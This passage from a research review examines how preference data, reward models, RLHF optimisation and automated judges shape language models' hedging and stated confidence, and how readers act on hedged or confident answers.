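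### How a model could learn to hedge by topic

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common medicines and 100 about minor historical figures, and gets 90 of the medicine questions and 50 of the history questions right. Raters can rarely check the answers, so a wrong one usually scores as well as a right one. But they add 0.2 points for hedging in a medicine answer, because it sounds responsible, and subtract 0.2 points for hedging in a history answer, because it sounds evasive.

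The bonus for hedging a medicine answer is the same whether the model is 99% or 60% sure of it. The penalty for hedging a history answer doesn't depend on the model's confidence either. The model therefore scores highest if it hedges every medicine answer and no history answer. A reader who checks only the hedged answers then checks 100 answers, finds 10 errors and misses the other 50.

The table shows how well these hedges separate right answers from wrong ones, and what happens if medicine is the harder topic instead.

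| Right answers | Hedged answers right | Plain answers right | AUROC, all 200 answers | AUROC within each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on medicine, 50 on history | 90% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 50 on medicine, 90 on history | 50% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.50 |

If a model hedges purely by topic, its hedges on medical questions look informative when those questions are harder than the others, because the hedged answers are then wrong more often. But the reader learns from them only that the question was about medicine, which they already knew. A study that pools several topics can therefore report good discrimination for such a model. If the sensitive questions happen to be easy, the study can report discrimination worse than chance.

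Real raters probably respond to both topic and doubt. Suppose a hedge earns a points because of the topic and a further k × q points, where q is the probability that the answer is wrong. Hedging then pays whenever

q > −a / k

With k = 0.5 and the same bonus and penalty as before, the model should hedge a history answer once it is more than 40% likely to be wrong, and should still hedge every medicine answer. "Probably" would then signal serious doubt in history but give no information about doubt in medicine, which is one way a marker's meaning could differ between tasks. For k to be above zero, raters also have to recognise doubtful answers, and they often miss errors, though they can easily tell the topic from the question.

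Some extra caution is defensible on topics such as medicine, where mistakes do more harm. If a wrong answer about a medicine is 100 times as bad for a reader as the effort of checking it, any answer that is more than 1% likely to be wrong is worth checking. But if a model says "probably" because the stakes are high, the reader can't tell a settled dose from a guess. The model can instead signal the stakes with advice such as "check with a pharmacist" and use hedges only to express doubt. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, has a theme called "responding under uncertainty" that penalises both missing and needless hedges, so hedging everything is a poor strategy there.

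### Doubt and refusal in seven datasets

If raters' preferences depend on context, different preference datasets should reward different wording. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences without choosing features in advance. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and, for each comparison, subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into recurring features, on the results. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical comparison. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that matched the feature's behaviour on new examples.

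Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the two answers were equally long. The table lists these changes, in percentage points, for the features closest to hedging.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's assistant data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
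| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Cautious and noncommittal, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and controversies) | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions, not uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
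| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language | +3 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 |

In most of these results, raters penalize expressions of doubt. Movva and colleagues found a sharp conflict over refusal. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, while in LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31. LMArena users often voted against answers that had correctly refused a toxic request. Raters disagree much less about expressions of doubt, so counting refusals as hedges would exaggerate their disagreement about hedging.

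Even the features about doubt don't measure hedging alone. The descriptions for HH-RLHF and PRISM refer to uncertainty expressed instead of an answer. A rater who dislikes evasive replies may not object to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", because it does give an answer. The tentative language feature in PKU-SafeRLHF is the closest to ordinary hedging, and its effect is small and positive.

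PRISM provides the best hint that raters' preferences depend on the kind of question. Its raters marked answers down for asserting definite opinions, but also for declining to express any view on a controversial topic, which carried a 14-point penalty. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage, but with balance. However, a balanced answer to a question such as whether abortion should be legal can report with complete confidence that people disagree, without expressing doubt about any fact. A preference for balance could still teach a model to write "some would argue" on contested topics, which readers might mistake for uncertainty.

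The feature descriptions are also imprecise. Two PRISM features have nearly the same description, a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, yet one was associated with a 5-point higher chance of winning and the other with an 8-point lower chance. The researchers warn that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to, and that the features predict raters' choices but may not cause them.

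The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, which leaves the largest gap in the evidence on the topic explanation. They expected correctness to dominate raters' choices on those questions and thought their method would be unlikely to detect correctness. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about trivia, where the topic explanation predicts that raters disfavor hedging.

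### Can training pick up a preference that applies to one kind of question?

The topic explanation also requires training to keep preferences about different topics separate. Another experiment by Movva and colleagues suggests that a reward model can do this, at least for refusals. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety items in a standard test, where guessing would have scored 25%. When the researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, the safety score rose to 46.2%, while scores on mathematics, instruction-following and other skills stayed about the same.

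A preference can also spread beyond the questions that produced it. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that raters found these mentions irrelevant, as people who had asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website got advice about thrift shops or renewable energy. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model could penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. Similarly, if raters rejected needless hedges on easy questions, the penalty could carry over to hard ones, and the model would then hedge too little regardless of topic.

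The researchers also tested how much the prompt affects raters' choices. They predicted those choices from the two answers alone, then added information about the prompt and how it combined with the answers. This should have improved the predictions if raters' preferences reversed from one kind of prompt to another. The average AUROC, which here measures how well the predictions separated chosen answers from rejected ones, rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. This is weak evidence against strong topic effects in general, because an effect confined to hedges would barely change an average over all wording, and the test did not include the questions with objective answers.

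### The same trait in three collections

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, started from a list of 40 traits instead of discovering them. The list has separate traits for expressing doubt ("acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more") and refusing ("refuses to answer the question"), and another for making more confident statements. For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which one, if either, showed more of each trait.

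The researchers define relevance as the share of comparisons in which one answer showed more of the trait. They then measure how far raters' choices agreed with the trait beyond chance, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 2 × (share of these comparisons in which raters chose the answer with more of the trait) − 1

Strength is κ multiplied by relevance. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero can mean either that raters don't care about the trait or that the answers rarely differ in it. The next table separates the two by converting the published values of κ back into the share of choices. The arena data come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and MultiPref combines prompts from several older collections.

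| Trait | Measure | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | Relevance | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | Raters chose it | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| | Strength | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Makes more confident statements | Relevance | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Raters chose it | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| | Strength | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refuses to answer | Relevance | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
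| | Raters chose it | 59% | 13% | 34% |
| | Strength | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured confident statements by similar margins. Of the 40 traits, this one varied least between datasets. The preference was almost identical in everyday arena conversations and in PRISM, which consists of conversations about controversial and value-laden subjects. The topic explanation would predict a weaker preference in PRISM.

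The effect of acknowledging uncertainty seems to differ across datasets. Raters clearly favored answers with less of it in the arena, but it made little difference in the other two. Refusals often admit a limitation too ("I don't have access to that information"), so the penalty for refusing could be lowering the figures for doubt. If every answer counted as refusing also counted as acknowledging limitations, removing those comparisons would leave raters choosing the answer with more doubt about 50% of the time in MultiPref, 51% in the arena and 60% in PRISM. The true overlap is surely smaller. With half that overlap, the figure would be 45% in the arena and 52% in PRISM.

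Raters on contested topics may well favour some acknowledgement of uncertainty once refusals are set aside, while arena users are indifferent or mildly against it. The difference could come from the topics, but it could also come from the people, since arena users vote on their own questions for free and PRISM recruited participants for a study. Findeis and colleagues caution that the same raters might encourage different traits in a different context. They labelled the arena conversations by topic, so it should be feasible to compare medical and trivia questions within that dataset.

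The measurements also depend on how accurately Gemini judges the traits. Two of the researchers checked ten traits by hand on 101 comparisons, and their agreement on whether confidence was relevant was barely above chance (κ = 0.10). They did not check acknowledging uncertainty. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes rated confidence very differently. Gemini rated GPT-5.1's chat version slightly less confident than GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Claude rated it much more confident (0.44). The agreement across datasets on confident statements may therefore partly reflect what Gemini counts as confident, which might include fuller or better-organised answers.

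### Trust on health, law and religion

A larger set of votes allows some comparison between topics. For Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about subjects they chose. They compared the models on four dimensions, one of which was trust and ethics, and picked an overall winner. The report covers votes up to June 2026.

In about 17% of the decisive votes, raters chose one answer overall but rated the other higher on at least one dimension. Cases where that dimension was trust were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion. If cautious wording helps earn trust, its advantage on these sensitive topics may show up in the trust rating without deciding the vote, in which case a developer who trained only on overall winners would miss it. But trust can depend on many things besides hedging, and Prolific does not report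 hedges by topic.

Across all topics, Prolific found that the better-calibrated answer was slightly less likely to win. An advantage of one standard deviation in calibration multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 0.91, which lowers a 50% chance to 48%. A language model scored calibration from the conversation, so the score reflects how appropriate the hedging looked, not how often answers with that wording were right.

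There is some reason to distrust explanations of why people prefer committed answers, at least when a language model writes them. Prolific had a model explain raters' choices, and the model proposed features such as committing to a recommendation. When the company scored the same features without revealing the winner, the features made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been shown the outcome.

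When two datasets have different raters, a difference between them could come from the raters' voting habits instead of from the questions. Prolific sorted votes by how the dimensions related to the overall choice, for example whether all of them agreed or one went against it. People who had shown a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, even on other topics and with other models. Age, country and other demographic details explained almost none of this. Two groups of raters could therefore match on every demographic measure and still differ in how much weight they give to trust.

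### Models already hedge more on opinions

Raters' preferences are relevant to the topic explanation only if models do hedge more on some topics than on others. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student's experiment published on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 objective ones, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. Each question came in three versions: alone, with an invitation to add caveats, and with a demand for "a straight answer". GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in the 900 replies from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

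| Version of the prompt | Subjective questions | Objective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to add caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Question alone | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The models hedged far more on subjective questions, as the topic explanation predicts. But the same result would appear if hedging depended only on uncertainty, because the objective questions were very easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. The experiment included no obscure factual questions, which would have distinguished the two explanations. It also didn't check whether answers were correct, and its scoring counted "it depends" as a hedge even when the answer does depend on something.

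A user's impatient demand removed most of the hedging on subjective questions, although impatience has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. A gentle invitation to add caveats produced some even on objective questions. All three models, for example, hedged heavily on the number of continents when invited to, although that question does have more than one accepted answer. Hedging in these models evidently follows cues in the prompt that are unrelated to accuracy, which makes it more plausible that a topic could be such a cue.

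Asked to remove its qualifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated in one reply that eating meat is unethical, then added that this answer was misleading without them. No other reply in the experiment did this. *Demands Are All You Need* suggests that models learned to hedge on divisive questions because human raters like nuance there, but the experiment included no preference data and no models from before preference training. It also used one reply per prompt and a judge whose scores exactly matched a human rater's 67% of the time.

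### Separating topic from doubt

None of these studies had the same raters judge the same claims with and without hedges across different kinds of question. The idea that topic explains when raters reward caution or confidence is therefore still an inference from datasets that also differ in their raters, prompts and models.

The missing experiment would need both easy and hard questions within every topic. In medicine, these could be a well-established fact about a common drug and an obscure interaction, and in history, a famous date and a forgotten one. If raters were responding to uncertainty, they would favour hedges more on the harder questions in every topic, whereas if they were responding to topic, they would favour hedges even on the well-established drug fact and reject them even on the forgotten date.

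Asking the same questions before and after preference training could show whether it teaches models to hedge by topic. Suppose that after training, a model hedges a drug fact that it repeats in every sample, but states a date without hedging even though its answer changes from sample to sample. If the model did neither before, preference training is the likely cause. If it already did both, the habit came from an earlier stage.

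## How reward models treat hedges, and what optimisation does with that

During RLHF, a language model learns from a reward model's scores, not directly from raters' choices, so the reward model could weaken or amplify a slight dislike of hedges among raters. Reward models are easier to study than raters because researchers can have them score the same answer with and without a hedge. In most of these tests, the hedge lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong. Training on such scores discourages hedging even on answers that are almost certainly wrong, and a small difference in score can be enough to remove nearly all hedges.

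### The same answer, with and without a hedge

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on the four preference datasets they audited. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies based on 30 common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. People in the same study, however, relied on plain statements and strengtheners about equally often.

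The replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", and never named a capital. The scores therefore measure the effect of the phrase alone, in fragments unlike the complete answers the reward model was trained on. The order of the three scores is probably more reliable than the distances between them.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on complete answers to school arithmetic problems, MMLU exam questions, BIG-bench reasoning tasks, and factual questions from PlausibleQA, which have believable wrong options. Each answer appeared once as "The answer is…" and once as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

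The table averages results over the four datasets, weighting each equally. In the middle column, both versions give the same wrong answer, so a good reward model should score the hedged one higher. The last column shows how much less often the reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) |
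|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 8B | 13% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 27.1 |

Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest drop, but it was close to chance on these questions even without hedges, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The Llama-based Skywork model, which led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on the arithmetic questions.

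The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The test used a single, fairly strong hedge, and a mild "probably" might lower an answer's score less.

### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with numbers. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each answer. One copy ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10, the other with one from 0 to 3. An added instruction explained the scale.

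ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,884 of the chosen answers and the low-confidence copy higher for 89. That is defensible, since a good answer deserves high confidence. But for the rejected answers, the high-confidence copy still scored higher in 2,598 cases and the low-confidence copy in only 374. The preference for high confidence fell from 97% for chosen answers to 87% for rejected ones, so answer quality had some influence, but far too little.

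Leng and colleagues also tested Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained with DPO. Such a model can double as a reward model, scoring an answer by how much training raised its probability. It favoured high confidence in about 60% of the chosen answers and 59% of the rejected ones. This bias is much milder, but it hardly depended on whether the answer was good or bad.

Confidence scores could also outweigh the quality of an answer. Without them, ArmoRM rated the rejected answer higher in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen one had a low score. Rejected answers are not always factually wrong, so these results concern quality in general, not just accuracy.

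Leng and colleagues tested whether the bias reaches language models by comparing two released models with versions that had gone through preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the models' stated confidence covered a wider range before preference training, while afterwards they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Their own training runs give less clear evidence. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and tested them on six datasets with two styles of prompt. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their published figures calibration error rose in only 11 of 24 comparisons. Accuracy usually improved, which by itself makes an overconfident model better calibrated.

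A control run provides better evidence. In ordinary PPO, no training prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had nothing to act on. In the control run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. Here are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

| Dataset | ECE: before PPO | ECE: ordinary PPO | ECE: control run | AUROC: before PPO | AUROC: ordinary PPO | AUROC: control run |
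|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

On SciQ, the control model answered 90.4% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.096, exactly what it would have scored by claiming full confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. Changing the prompts in the same way had much less effect on Mistral 7B, which was trained against a different reward model. These runs support a causal link between a biased reward model and inflated numerical confidence. They don't measure hedges, and they suggest that preference training affects an expression of confidence mainly when the training answers contain it.

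### When a hedge earns more reward

Whether a model gains by hedging depends on how the reward treats right and wrong answers. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. A plain answer earns a if it is right and b if it is wrong, while a hedged answer earns c if it is right and d if it is wrong. The expected rewards are

plain: p × a + (1 − p) × b

hedged: p × c + (1 − p) × d

The hedged answer earns more when (1 − p)(d − b) > p(a − c). The left side is what the hedge saves if the answer turns out to be wrong, and the right side is what it costs if the answer turns out to be right. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, hedging pays when

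p < (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c))

Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one when neither is hedged, and 0.8 and 0.3 when they are. Hedging then adds 0.3 to the reward for a wrong answer and takes 0.2 off the reward for a right one, so it earns more on average when the chance of being right is below 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. An answer that is 50% likely to be right earns 0.55 with a hedge and 0.50 without one. At 80%, it earns 0.70 with a hedge and 0.80 without. A model trained on this reward should hedge the answers it is less than 60% sure of, so its hedges would be informative. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain on wrong answers to the loss on right ones. To raise it to 80%, the gain would have to be four times the loss.

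Now let d = −0.2, so that a hedged wrong answer earns less than a plain wrong one. The plain answer then earns 0.2 more at every value of p. Even an answer that is only 10% likely to be right earns 0.10 without a hedge and −0.10 with one. Hedging never raises the expected reward when d is at most b and a is greater than c, so even a model that could identify all its mistakes would score highest by stating them plainly.

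Fein and colleagues say a reward model should rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. Under that ranking, hedging has a higher expected reward than answering directly when the answer is doubtful enough. Most of their measurements instead match the second example, with d below b.

Raters don't have to dislike hedges strongly for a reward to penalise them. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones and like hedged answers even slightly less, hedging lowers the reward by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong.

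### From a slight preference to a large one

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues audited, plain texts won at most about 54.5% of their comparisons with hedged ones. Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

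Training fits the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. A 54.5 to 45.5 split in those choices corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.545 / 0.455), or about 0.18.

The language model then trains to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second model's probabilities have moved from the first's. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

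π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by exp(0.18 / β). The next table shows how this changes the share of plain answers. The numbers are illustrative and are calculated on the assumption that each pair of answers differs only in the hedge.

| KL weight β | Odds multiplied by | Plain answers, starting from 50% | Plain answers, starting from 20% |
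|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54.5% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 97% | 90% |

At a weight of 1, a model that starts out hedging half its answers ends up matching the raters' split. At lower weights it favours the style raters preferred much more strongly than they did, because it maximises its score instead of copying their proportions. At a weight of 0.05, even a model that starts out hedging four answers in five ends up hedging one in ten.

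Real training can fall short of this or exceed it. Developers often stop before the optimum, and some rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a given weight. The reward model may also learn a larger difference than the raters' choices justify. If OpenAssistant's scores for bare phrases carried over to complete answers, the gap of 5.88 between plain and hedged replies would imply that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found no preference close to that strong when they audited the data.

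Amplification does not harm calibration if the reward is sound. In the first example from the derivation, hedging earns more reward when an answer is less than 60% likely to be right. Suppose the model starts with equal shares of plain and hedged answers. At a weight of 0.1, it would state 73% of its answers plainly when they are 80% likely to be right, and 38% when they are 50% likely. Lowering the weight to 0.05, which strengthens optimisation, would change these figures to 88% and 27%. Stronger optimisation would therefore make hedges more informative under this reward, whereas a reward that always favours plain answers removes hedges at every level of confidence.

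Sampling at a higher temperature corrected much of the miscalibration in Anthropic's RLHF models, but it doesn't seem to restore hedging. When Zhou and colleagues sampled from RLHF-trained models at the maximum temperature, strengtheners still outnumbered hedges.

### Taking the penalty out of a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. They gave it pairs of answers that were identical except for the hedge and recorded its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the final score. Subtracting the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They scaled p to length 1 and removed it from the activations h of each new answer:

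h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes the entire component along p, and the reward model computes its score from what is left. If the last step is linear, as it is in most reward models, the average score difference between hedged and plain versions of the example answers becomes zero. The reward can still favour the hedged version of some answers and the plain version of others.

After the repair, no model lost more than 1.8 points of accuracy when the right answer was hedged. The reward models scored a hedged wrong answer above its unhedged version 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. That is far better than before, but an ideal reward model would do so nearly always.

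Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. The table shows how often each model then scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version, again averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Before repair: ranked correctly | Before repair: ranked wrongly | After repair: ranked correctly | After repair: ranked wrongly |
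|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 70% | 54% | 59% | 40% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 99% | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 97% | 92% | 68% | 48% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 74% | 72% | 33% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 94% | 65% | 39% |

Before the repair, the Skywork models scored the direct version higher almost regardless of whether they could identify the answer as correct. Afterwards, they scored it higher mostly when they could. The models therefore already contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but the general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

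The repair left the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, unchanged at 70.1%, but it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in the newly preferred answers at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for the answers they replaced, so the direction also captures hedging in other wording.

But as a side effect, the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers on that test shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 in one Skywork model. Since the trained model depends on r / β, a developer who kept the same KL weight would also train less strongly on every other quality.

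Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues repeated the procedure for labels of low, medium and high confidence, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI's. Removing only half of the component avoided the loss in both of those models.

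Fein and colleagues showed that a reward model can stop penalising hedges. They did not train a language model against the repaired scores, so their results leave open whether a model trained this way would hedge its less reliable answers.

### Right-or-wrong grading as a rival explanation

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination without assuming a bias against doubt. They argue that some errors arise in pretraining because a model can't distinguish certain false statements from true ones, and that these errors persist because developers optimise models for tests, most of which reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while a refusal earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists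 widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and names biased reward models as a further cause.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) instead blames preference training, arguing that it rewards models for seeming reliable and that truth has no effect on the reward. The essay relies on philosophical argument and examples. Its claim about truth is too strong, because when answers contained no hedges, the four newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests scored the right answer above a wrong one more than half the time.

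The grading explanation accounts for missing refusals better than for missing hedges. A grader who checks only the answer gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" the same mark as "It's Nouakchott". In the notation above, a equals c and b equals d, so hedging makes no difference to the reward. Deducting k points for each wrong answer would make refusing worthwhile whenever p is below k / (1 + k), which is 0.5 for a deduction of one point and 0.75 for three. The deduction would not change the incentive to hedge unless the grader also gave hedged answers different marks.

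But graders don't always ignore the wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests language models used as judges, which developers often use in place of human graders. The researchers took 2,000 answers that people had marked right or wrong, added common hedges or strengtheners, and asked five models to mark them against reference answers. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted GPT-4's answers as correct.

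| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

If these rates served as rewards, hedging would lower the reward for both right and wrong answers with GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers slightly more often. A benchmark that is meant to ignore tone can therefore penalise hedges through its grader. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut that figure to 22.8%. The penalty reversed the ranking of the two models, though marking down needless hedges might be reasonable when choosing the better answer.

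Human judges in the same study showed no such bias. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 answers against reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% for hedged ones. A sample this small could miss a bias of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's. The raters who produce preference data usually have no reference answer, so the result fits the idea that judges penalise hedges most when they can't check the claim.

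Changing one possible cause at a time would show how much each contributes to the loss of hedges. If a developer trained a model only on automatically checked right-or-wrong rewards and its hedges disappeared along with its refusals, then grading alone could produce confident wording. If the refusals disappeared but the hedges remained until the developer added preference scores, the reward model would be the likelier cause. A second check would be to change either how benchmarks score errors or the preference data, while keeping the other fixed.

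Leng and colleagues' control run already offers some evidence of this kind. Their two PPO runs used the same starting model, reward model and benchmarks. Llama 3 8B's stated confidence lost its connection with accuracy only in the run where the reward model received confidence scores. Right-or-wrong grading can't explain that difference, though it may explain why models attempt questions they should decline.

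A reward model may be biased against hedges even if its raters did not dislike them. If hedged answers in the preference data were worse on average, the model could have learned to associate hedging with bad answers and so give good hedged answers lower scores too. Researchers could test this by training a second reward model on comparisons in which hedged and plain answers are right equally often. If the penalty disappeared, it would have come from the quality of the answers, but if it remained, that would suggest the raters disliked hedges.

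## How readers act on hedges and confident wording

In experiments, readers check or reject hedged answers far more often than plain ones, and they treat a plain statement much like a claim of certainty. Whether this improves their decisions depends mostly on which answers are hedged. Readers accepted far fewer mistakes when researchers hedged only the mistaken answers, but there was no clear benefit when the model's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged.

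### A game about capital cities

Zhou and colleagues tested readers on some of the hardest capital cities from a trivia website, so that few would know the answers. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions, each paired with a reply from a fictional assistant called Marvin that stopped before naming a city. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply had a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's…", and about as often when it had neither a strengthener nor a hedge. When it had a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

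Participants had only the wording to judge by and could look the answer up without penalty, so these figures show how people read the phrases when they have nothing else to consider. The result for plain statements matters most in ordinary use, since models rarely hedge unless asked. Participants were split on whether to rely on phrases that expressed moderate certainty.

Three further experiments, each with 25 new people, used complete answers and gave feedback over 50 rounds. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one experiment, strengtheners appeared only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. In the early rounds, participants relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with hedges. After 20 rounds, they relied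 on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with hedges.

In the other two experiments, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and reliable in the last 30.

| Misleading answers in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

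People recovered fully from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues say that participants who saw overconfident answers relied on Marvin too much, because in the first 20 rounds they relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners, when only 66% of those answers were right. But under the game's rules, relying on an answer that is 66% likely to be right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns nothing, so someone who could judge only by the wording should have relied on every answer with a strengthener.

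The lasting harm may even have been that these participants relied too little on confident answers. They relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the study's comparison group. If the 9% rate held in the last 30 rounds, and half of the answers in those rounds were hedged, misplaced trust in hedged answers would explain only about a third of the remaining mistakes. The rest would have come from participants looking up about one in five of the confident answers that were right. Five bad experiences seem to have made people wary of confident wording even after it had become reliable.

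All the participants lived in the United States, and the groups were small. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who were trying but read the markers differently, which would make readers look more skilled and more alike than they are.

### What readers infer from an explanation

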